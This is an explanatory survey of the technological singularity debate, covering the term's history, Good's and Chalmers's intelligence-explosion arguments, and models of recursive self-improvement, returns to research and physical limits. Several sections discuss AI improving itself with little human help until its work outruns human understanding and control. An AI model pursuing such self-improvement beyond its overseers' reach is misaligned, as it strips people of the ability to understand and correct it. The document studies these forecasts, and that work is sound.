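# The singularity debate: when general AI arrives, and when machine learning outruns human understanding

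## What the singularity means, and the two questions asked about it

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed point in history at which machines smarter than people make technology change too fast, or too strangely, for people to predict or follow. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematics and astrophysics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows past every finite limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero. In astrophysics, it is the centre of a black hole, hidden behind an "event horizon" from which no light returns. Debate about a technological singularity goes back to the 1950s and tends to treat two questions as one. The arrival question is when, if ever, AI will be as general as a human mind. The understanding question is when, if ever, machines will learn and discover faster than people can follow.

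### How the word got its meanings

The earliest well-known use of the term is second-hand. Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, is a memoir of the mathematician and computing pioneer, a friend of Ulam's who had died the year before. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence comes just after a remark of von Neumann's that people might one day stop caring about science. It does not make clear which of the two men supplied the word, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

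The statistician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. His 1965 paper gave the idea its standard form. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would work on.

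Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine article and then in an essay for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as the point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge thought von Neumann had still had normal progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman intellect essential. Without it, he wrote, the world would get merely "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He saw AI as only one way to achieve superhuman intellect. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely with their computers, or biologists might improve the brain.

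Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the idea to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near*. The book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would stay finite, and that the curve would only look vertical to someone approaching it. He also expected people to merge with their technology and become far smarter. In his account, the "rupture" exists for unenhanced humans, so whether people fall behind depends partly on who still counts as "people".

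The term "singularity" had so many meanings that in 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating change (Kurzweil).** The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and that forecasters can therefore date the arrival of AI with fair precision.
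- **Event horizon (Vinge).** All progress so far has come from human brains, and technology that improves on those brains will make a future different in kind. In the strong version that future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a smarter mind would take an equally smart one.
- **Intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself).** Minds that can enhance intelligence close a feedback loop. In the strong version each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and the process runs up to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

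The core claims support one another, but the strong ones tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions for 2099. Extending the trend is unjustified if nobody can predict what smarter minds will do, and it gives far too low a forecast if research starts to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The remaining pair of strong claims also conflict, because someone who calls the future absolutely unpredictable cannot also predict that intelligence will surge to its physical limits, though Yudkowsky does not work through that case. These differences affect how to interpret evidence, since a long, smooth trend in computing power supports Kurzweil's strong claim but gives almost no support to a chain reaction.

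In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished three senses of the term by strength. The loose sense is ever faster change with unpredictable consequences. The moderate sense, which he took to be the core one, is Good's intelligence explosion. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. This last sense rests on a simple calculation. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so the total never passes four years, however many doublings there are. Chalmers grants that physics rules out the infinity, but he thinks speed and intelligence could still go far beyond the human range first.

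### Who asks which question

The answer to the arrival question depends on what "general" means. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Chalmers set his bar for human-level AI at the intelligence of an average person. Kurzweil wanted the full "range and subtlety" of human intelligence, which is much more than "most tasks". These definitions share the idea of AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do, but they differ on how much of that range a system must cover and how well. Narrow AI, by contrast, equals or beats people at particular jobs, such as reading electrocardiograms or landing aircraft.

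Superintelligence is a much higher standard, requiring an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains. Chalmers suggested that it should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Good and Vinge were mainly interested in minds beyond the human level. Vinge thought that if people could build a machine equal to themselves, they would build a better one soon after.

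Kurzweil separated the two questions more clearly than anyone else in this early literature. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he called the matching of human intelligence "just the precursor". He placed the Singularity itself later, when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced people to follow. Ulam's sentence bears only on the understanding question, as do some recent remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said on a podcast in December 2026 that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He wanted governments to cap how far the models' intelligence may exceed that of people, so that people could "still understand" what was going on and forecast the future reasonably well, a concern that hardly depends on whether the models are general.

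The understanding question has at least three readings, and writers switch between them. One is that machines learn faster than people. *The Six Epochs* relies on this reading when Kurzweil points out that machines can pass a skill to one another at enormous speed, while people have to teach it through language. But "faster" can refer to time or to the amount of experience needed. A program may master a game in an afternoon and still need millions of practice games, far more than any person plays in a lifetime. It learns quickly but has poor sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

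In another reading, machines produce results that work, such as a proof, a design or a chess move, but people cannot understand why they work. This is close to what Vinge meant by discarding our models, and it seems to be what troubles Altman, who said that things people cannot understand may also be harder to control.

Another possible reading is that change outruns society's ability to adapt. Experts could understand every invention, and there could still be too many each year for schools, courts and employers to absorb. Ulam's sentence fits this reading best, and Kurzweil's definition, in which human life is irreversibly transformed, fits it well. Vinge's unabsorbed "glut" also fits, but he refused to call that a singularity.

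### Why the questions come apart

Four examples show that an answer to one question does not settle the other. Here "follow" has the sense of following results.

| | People can follow its work | Its work outruns people |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A pocket calculator | A chess engine |
| **General** | An assistant at the level of an ordinary clerk | A superintelligence |

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost to a computer in 1997, and the best engines now choose moves that no grandmaster would find. People can see that these moves win but often cannot explain why. Yet a chess engine cannot write a letter. An AI assistant that could do any desk job about as well as an ordinary clerk would be the reverse case. It would count as human-level AI by Chalmers's average-person standard, but anyone in the office could still read its memos and check its sums.

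But the clerk's place in the table depends on the reading. A company could run ten million copies of that assistant. Even if people could understand every memo the copies wrote, offices might change faster than workers could retrain or legislators could respond. So on the social reading, ordinary intelligence could be enough for a singularity if there were a great deal of it.

Most of these writers connect the two questions through recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, with little or no human help. AI research is intellectual work, so a fully general AI could do it. If the resulting systems were better at AI research than their makers, the cycle could repeat. In an intelligence explosion, the cycle speeds up as it repeats, and AI far surpasses human ability. Kurzweil placed this process between the "precursor" and the Singularity,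 with machines gaining access to their own design and improving it in ever quicker cycles. Altman means the same process when he asks for limits on how fast and how far "full RSI" may go.

General AI and runaway improvement need not arrive together. After general AI arrives, each further improvement might be harder than the last, so that progress continues at a manageable pace. Or a system might be excellent at AI research but poor at much else. Runaway improvement could then start before general AI existed, and the question of when machine learning will outrun human understanding would become pressing first.

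### How engineers train a neural network

Improving a present-day AI system mostly means improving its neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of them. Training begins with random weights. The program takes an example, such as a stretch of text without its next word, and guesses what is missing. A formula scores how wrong the guess was. The program then uses calculus to work out which way a small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts every weight slightly that way. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Developers usually add later stages in which the network attempts whole tasks and the adjustments favour whatever scored well. Once the system is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, so a conversation with a user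 doesn't change them.

Nobody writes down the rules that the network ends up following. Müller (2020) observed in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that even an expert will typically not know how such a system identified a pattern, or what the pattern is. Interpretability researchers try to find out. This opacity is separate from the understanding question, because understanding a result is different from understanding the machine that produced it. A mathematician can check every line of a proof that came from an opaque network. And a programmer who wrote every rule of a chess program by hand may still be unable to explain one of its moves.

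### Two complaints: "speculative" and "overtaken"

Some critics find the subject speculative. Chalmers, who wanted philosophers to take it seriously, suspected that its "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off and left the discussion to internet forums and popular books. The philosopher David Thorstad, who takes the singularity to be a fundamental discontinuity in human history, calls the claims about it ambitious. Müller raised the possibility that the concern is "just a narrative about fictional AI based on human fears". He objected in particular that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to place every mind on a single scale of intelligence without discussing intelligence at length. But he added that even a very small chance of such a large event would justify talking about it.

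Other critics hold that the question of when general AI will arrive is out of date, because it already has. In 2023, the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that existing models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, and that people decades from now will recognise those models, despite their flaws, as its first true examples. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a later commentary in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks went further and argued that by reasonable standards generally intelligent machines already exist.

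A similar complaint applies to the understanding question. Chess players have lived for decades with machines they cannot follow, and Müller's examples of opaque decisions include a declined credit card and a refusal of bail. Altman's "eve" still puts the singularity in the very near future. The term "singularity" does little to settle such disputes because, as Sanders noted, it has no agreed measurable threshold.

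## The theory of self-improving machines and its critics

Good's 1965 paper makes the case for an intelligence explosion in one short paragraph. Most critics grant that clever machines could design somewhat cleverer ones, but doubt that the process would keep speeding up once the easy improvements had been made. Much of the later theory is an attempt to quantify that doubt.

### Good's argument in steps

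With its unstated assumptions filled in, Good's paragraph runs as follows.

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine will design machines better than people do, and can design one better than itself.
4. That machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
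5. So machine intelligence will climb step by step until it leaves human intelligence far behind.

Chalmers spelled out why a machine that is better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. People designed the machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. It can surpass that best machine because it is a better designer than people, so it can also surpass itself.

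Repeated improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, however. The sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on rises forever but never reaches 2. Good's argument requires the improvements to stay large, and his paragraph gives no reason why they should.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences exposed the gap in Good's argument with a parody, which Chalmers printed in 2012. Suppose people train a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect one. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains limit how much they can improve. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but rejects the parody has to explain how AI design is different. The obvious candidate is that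 an AI designer can rebuild the learner, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

### Chalmers's stricter version

In 2010 Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejected its conclusion had to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

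1. AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will exist soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concluded that, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long. He allowed centuries for "before long" and decades for "soon after". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage or a decision not to continue. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity. He thought the most likely defeater was a lack of will or active prevention.

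He gave two arguments for expecting AI at all. First, the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He later relied mainly on the simulation argument, because intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and any species able to ask the question must have had that luck.

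The move from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Brain simulation may not be either, because copying a brain more exactly doesn't make the copy more intelligent. Chalmers thought machine learning was more promising, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

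The crucial step in the argument, from AI+ to AI++, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no generation is ever more than about 21% above the starting point. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so seeing one generation improve on its designer is very little evidence of which series it belongs to.

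In support of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers observed that the computing pioneer Alan Turing differed relatively little from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, made two objections. The example comes from a single moment at the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself said in 2012 that he had no knockdown argument that AI++ was possible, and he regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper focused on the proportionality thesis.

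His argument does not require intelligence to be a single thing, which many critics doubt it is. It requires some ability that helps in building systems with that same ability, and programming may be one. Other abilities, such as doing science, would then grow along with programming to the extent that they are linked to it. Later work has mostly taken this approach and tried to measure the growth of AI software.

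### A model of the feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the feedback with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the pair need three months. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work needed triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If instead the second doubling takes three papers, the pair finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster still. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

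The returns to research, r, are the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative research effort is all the work anyone has done on the problem so far. Software quality doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful research, either by running twice as many copies of the AI or by running more capable copies.

Doubling quality once takes 1/r doublings of cumulative effort, which multiplies total effort by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing that work is twice as productive as it was for the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

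| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | The whole endless series ends after about 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | The whole endless series ends after about 110 months |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Exponential growth |
| 0.5 | Twice | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Growth in a straight line |

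In continuous form, quality S grows at a rate proportional to S^(2 − 1/r). When r is above 1, the exponent is too, and S reaches infinity in a finite time. Chalmers's very strict singularity, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, is the extreme case, where r is infinite and improvements never get harder to find.

Software can improve quickly even in a fizzle. Eth and Davidson work out a case in which r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but software still improves roughly thirtyfold in a little under a year. They estimate that this is very roughly as fast as AI was progressing when they wrote, counting the gains from better and more numerous chips. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down from its starting pace, but not the starting pace itself, which may matter more over the first year or two.

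### Weak and strong singularities

In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) distinguishes between a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong singularity, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity doesn't require accelerating improvement, since a machine that improves slowly but steadily will eventually surpass human intelligence if human intelligence stays fixed.

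His own model is of the strong kind. While people are the engineers, AI improves exponentially. Once AI matches its engineers, it takes over their job, and the growth rate becomes proportional to AI's own level. As an illustration, he assumed that people were 100 times ahead and that AI doubled every 18 months, as processors did. AI then catches up in about ten years and reaches infinity about two years later. He conceded that processor speed is a poor measure of intelligence. The dates are therefore unreliable, and the model is more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the assumed link between the engineer's intelligence and the rate of progress. If the rate grows only with the logarithm of intelligence, AI still improves faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity.

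No real system could reach infinity either. In the r = 2 example, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours and leave software a million times better than at the start. But Forethought, a research organisation that has published much of the recent work on the subject, estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. If every doubling needed a new training run, the acceleration would stop at the fifth doubling, after nearly three years, and growth would be only exponential from then on. Even without that delay, signals take time to cross a chip, energy is finite, and a fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of different programs. As software nears such limits, r has to fall. Kendiukhov defended the infinite curve as an idealisation that marks a change of regime, which is reasonable as long as readers don't treat its date as a literal prediction.

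*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raised the related quibble that many proponents argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite and so isn't a singularity in the mathematical sense. Walsh, an AI researcher, also noted that exponential growth becomes a straight line when intelligence is plotted on a logarithmic scale. He still expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. In Kendiukhov's terms, he accepted a weak singularity but doubted that growth would run away.

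### Estimates of r

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) give the fullest published estimate. They start with a figure from the research institute Epoch AI for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then adjust the figure for a scenario in which AI has taken over all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed.

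| Adjustment | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Researchers get no extra chips for experiments | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines for which to invent new algorithms (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by 2030 (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

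Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Every adjustment they made is larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold of 1, and several are guesses. For instance, the cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two estimates of how fast image recognition became more efficient, with doubling times of 9 and 16 months. They think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. That figure follows largely from their range, since 58% of it lies above 1 on the logarithmic scale they used.

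Other estimates from historical data vary just as widely, and they do not settle whether the true value is above or below 1. Epoch AI's figures across several fields of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that fall on both sides of 1, and warns that the data on research effort and on its results are both very imperfect.

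Davidson and Houlden's own formula contains an extra exponent, p, which slows the acceleration. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last. The exponent allows for researchers who get in one another's way when they work in parallel, and for experiments that need computing power as well as thought. The threshold for acceleration stays at r = 1. Under their median assumptions p is 0.3, and with r = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the series of doublings then ends after about ten years instead of 41 months.

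They still give a chance of about 60% that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress at the recent rate in under a year, and about 20% that it would make more than ten. The forecast depends mostly on the starting pace. They assume that full automation immediately makes software progress about eight times faster, and that software accounts for half of all AI progress. Together these give four years' worth of AI progress in a year, even if r is exactly 1 and progress doesn't accelerate afterwards. If r were slightly below 1, there would be no explosion, but much of the forecast would still hold.

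### Three feedback loops

AI could improve more than software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), also published by Forethought, describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI programs. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, construct the factories and build more chips. The paper measures the remaining room for improvement in factors of ten of "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the software that uses it.

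| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten, and 9 more with all the Sun's energy |

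All the numbers are very rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge, but the slowest loop is also the surest to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make robots, then twice as many robots can build twice as many more, and r is about 1 even without better designs. Any improvement pushes r higher, unless raw materials become scarce faster than people or machines find substitutes. Software has no similar guarantee that r will be about 1. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% with all three loops running together, leaving aside regulation, war and other human obstacles.

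The delays determine how sudden an intelligence explosion could be. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged at once, the same multiplier would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. He used the example to introduce the arithmetic, not as evidence about AI, but the same arithmetic implies that strong returns with a delay of years produce a slow explosion.

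Davidson and colleagues therefore consider several scenarios plausible. Software improvement might soon slow, with progress then accelerating over years as industry expanded. Software might instead improve about a thousandfold quickly, then stall until better chips arrived. Or a larger surge in software might shorten the delays in chipmaking, so that the other feedback loops started fast. They think a takeoff within minutes, hours or days is now very unlikely because training takes months and chips are limited, although the philosopher Nick Bostrom took that possibility seriously in 2014.

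### Diminishing returns

Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first, and he gives examples from several industries. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 while their research productivity dropped eighteenfold. He adds that the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, not from who is doing the research, so replacing human researchers with machines will not remove it.

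All this is compatible with an explosion, because the model already includes improvements getting harder to find, at a rate measured by r. Chip density doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while the eighteenfold rise in research effort amounts to a little over four doublings. Output therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which matches the figure that Davidson and colleagues use for chip technology. Thorstad's prime case of declining research productivity is thus also Davidson and colleagues' best evidence for strong returns. They expect the figure to be lower for thinking alone, since chip research also used more equipment over time, but it would have to fall a long way to reach 1.

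Thorstad has a better point about duration. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and even a mild decline in returns becomes severe over enough cycles. Davidson and Houlden partly concede this. In their model, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. From their median starting value of 1.2, r drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, which ends the acceleration. They place the limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten away, so the acceleration would last for between one and about three factors of ten. That is short by the standards of the older literature, and much less than the sustained acceleration Thorstad disputes.

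Walsh made a simpler version of the objection. If each generation of a system adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain stays bounded, however many generations there are. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had made the same point to Chalmers, who replied that his argument stipulates a minimum step between generations. That answers the logical objection, but nobody has shown that steps of that size are possible in practice. Walsh also cited Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that a "complexity brake" slows the study of the mind, because scientists need more specialised knowledge for each further advance. The brake may matter less for the software loop than Allen thought, because engineers have improved deep learning systems without first understanding cognition.

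Thorstad's remaining argument about returns is that growth in computing power does not bring proportional growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is strong evidence against inferring growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware. But the result depends partly on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each extra 400 points multiplying the expected odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Walsh's quibble about scales therefore applies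 to the sceptics' argument here too. Measuring AI by the amount of research it can do avoids this problem, but the data are much harder to collect.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the software loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because most ideas fail and only experiments show which. If automation multiplied the researchers while the number of chips stayed fixed, each researcher would have far fewer chips. Thorstad illustrates the general problem with arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit and the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

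Davidson and Houlden estimate how bad this would be. They imagine AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking. In their simple economic model, the fixed supply of chips and the crowding of researchers cut this to about 15 times as much progress. They also draw on a survey of five AI researchers, whose direct answers implied that software progress would speed up about ten times. The scenario *AI 2027* gives another estimate, of 21 times. Researchers consulted for it said they would be about 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. Davidson and Houlden settle on a speed-up of eight times, within a range of 2 to 32.

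The evidence for the estimate is thin, because it takes a handful of people's guesses about how they would manage with a tenth of their chips and extends them to a world in which each researcher has one nine-hundredth. The model also assumes that researchers can always substitute thought for computing power at a steady rate, so that ten times the thought, with the chips fixed, always multiplies progress by the same factor. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the true value is below 1, the chips set a limit on progress that no amount of extra thought can raise. Davidson and Houlden call the assumption important, and everything that follows in their forecast depends on it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

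On the other side, Eth and Davidson point out that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. A fixed stock of chips can therefore run more experiments of a given size each year, and training runs can become shorter. Sceptics can answer that small experiments often mislead, and that the tests that matter are nearly as large as the leading models. Davidson and Houlden reply that developers made their leading models larger as chips became plentiful, so the number of full-scale experiments they could run did not grow. Software still improved quickly, which suggests that progress did not depend on running a growing number of full-scale experiments.

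Neither side has a decisive argument, because nobody has seen a research programme in which the amount of thinking grew hundreds of times over while computing power stayed fixed. Measured speed-ups inside AI companies are more direct evidence, though these companies' chips have multiplied at the same time. Even if the sceptics are right about software, an intelligence explosion would only be delayed. More and better chips would eventually raise the limit on progress, but an explosion that needed new factories would take years to start instead of months.

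### Physical limits and S-curves

Rapid growth usually stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date, to world population growth and got a date in 2026. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but then the growth rate fell, and the projections Thorstad cites level off at around 11 billion by 2100. He uses this case to show that a curve's good fit to past acceleration is no evidence that the acceleration will last. He expects AI progress to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat, as energy and capital run short and the technology approaches physical limits. Some transistors, for example, are already only about ten atoms across.

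Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, modelled the history of AI as a stack of S-curves, one for each wave of technology. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest around 2024 and would fade by 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation started another. But their data are running totals of well-known AI systems and of research papers. Neither total measures what the systems can do, so a few systems could improve enormously while the totals barely rose. The leading models have kept improving quickly since 2024.

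Kurzweil responds to the S-curve objection by arguing that when one technology saturates, another takes over. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* calls this a questionable assumption, and as a general law it is, because nothing guarantees that a successor will be ready in time. The early part of an S-curve also looks almost exactly like exponential growth, so data from that part are little help in predicting where the curve will flatten.

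Estimates of how much more efficient AI software can become therefore have to come from elsewhere, and one comes from human learning. Davidson and Houlden put the computation a person's brain performs over a lifetime of learning at roughly 10^24 operations, and suppose that the first AI able to replace AI researchers will need 10^28 for its training. If so, software could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the brain. This part of the estimate is fairly solid because human brains already learn this efficiently, although estimates of the brain's computing power vary by many factors of ten. How far software could surpass the brain is much more speculative. Davidson and Houlden argue that the brain leaves room for improvement because people learn from too little material in their short lives, and spend only a small part of their time on material relevant to their work.

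Walsh observed that the limits of intelligence need not lie far above the human level, and no known law requires them to. But Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the maximum. Even a machine with no better ideas than a person's could run faster and in far more copies. Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, but whether they rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how far away they are, and estimates differ by ten orders of magnitude.

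### Objections about the nature of intelligence

Several of Walsh's arguments concern the nature of intelligence. One, adapted from Vinge, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so faster chips will not by themselves produce intelligence. This defeats any argument that relies on speed alone. It is much weaker against an argument that starts from machines already able to do research, because an engineer who thinks faster finishes more designs.

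Walsh also asked why runaway growth should begin at human intelligence. Science has repeatedly shown that people are less special than they thought, and he suspected proponents of assuming, without showing, that people are clever enough to start the process. The recent models place the threshold where AI can do the whole job of AI research, which may be above or below the general human level. Chalmers had already noted that a system far below human level could in principle start the process if it could improve itself. Whether people can build such a system remains an empirical question, as Walsh said.

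Walsh considered his point about "meta-intelligence", that being good at a task is different from being good at improving at it, one of the strongest. He wrote that deep learning had made machines much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself, which people still advanced by hard work. People also find it far easier to improve at a particular task than at learning in general.

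This was a fair description of the systems of 2016, since a speech recogniser cannot work on its own algorithm. But improving learning algorithms is also a task, and machines can learn to write the code, run the experiments and read the results. Eth and Davidson report that by early 2025 the best systems could beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, although people did better when both had longer. AI companies now say their models do a much larger share of the work. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because machines could do more of the work without raising the returns to it.

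Another of Walsh's objections comes from the theory of computation. Some problems require so much more work as they get larger that even exponential improvement in computers makes little difference, and no computer can solve others at all. Walsh conceded that much of AI relies on shortcuts that work well enough in practice. People also face these limits, so a machine that cannot solve such a problem perfectly may still solve it far better than any person, and that would be enough to surpass people.

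The most radical objection is that intelligence is not computable, so no program could ever have it. The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose defended versions of this view. Chalmers replied that an artificial system doesn't have to be a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain exploits unusual quantum processes, but if it does, engineers could in principle build something that exploits them too. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine of one computational class can never create a machine of a higher class. Chalmers thinks this still leaves plenty of room for machines to become more intelligent within a single class, which may well contain mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein.

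*Three AI Futures* gives a more down-to-earth version of the objection, which is that nobody knows how to describe some knowledge, such as common sense and practical skill, in a form that a computer can process. This was a serious difficulty when programmers had to write the rules by hand. It is a weaker objection to systems that learn from examples, since a network can pick up a skill that its makers could not have described.

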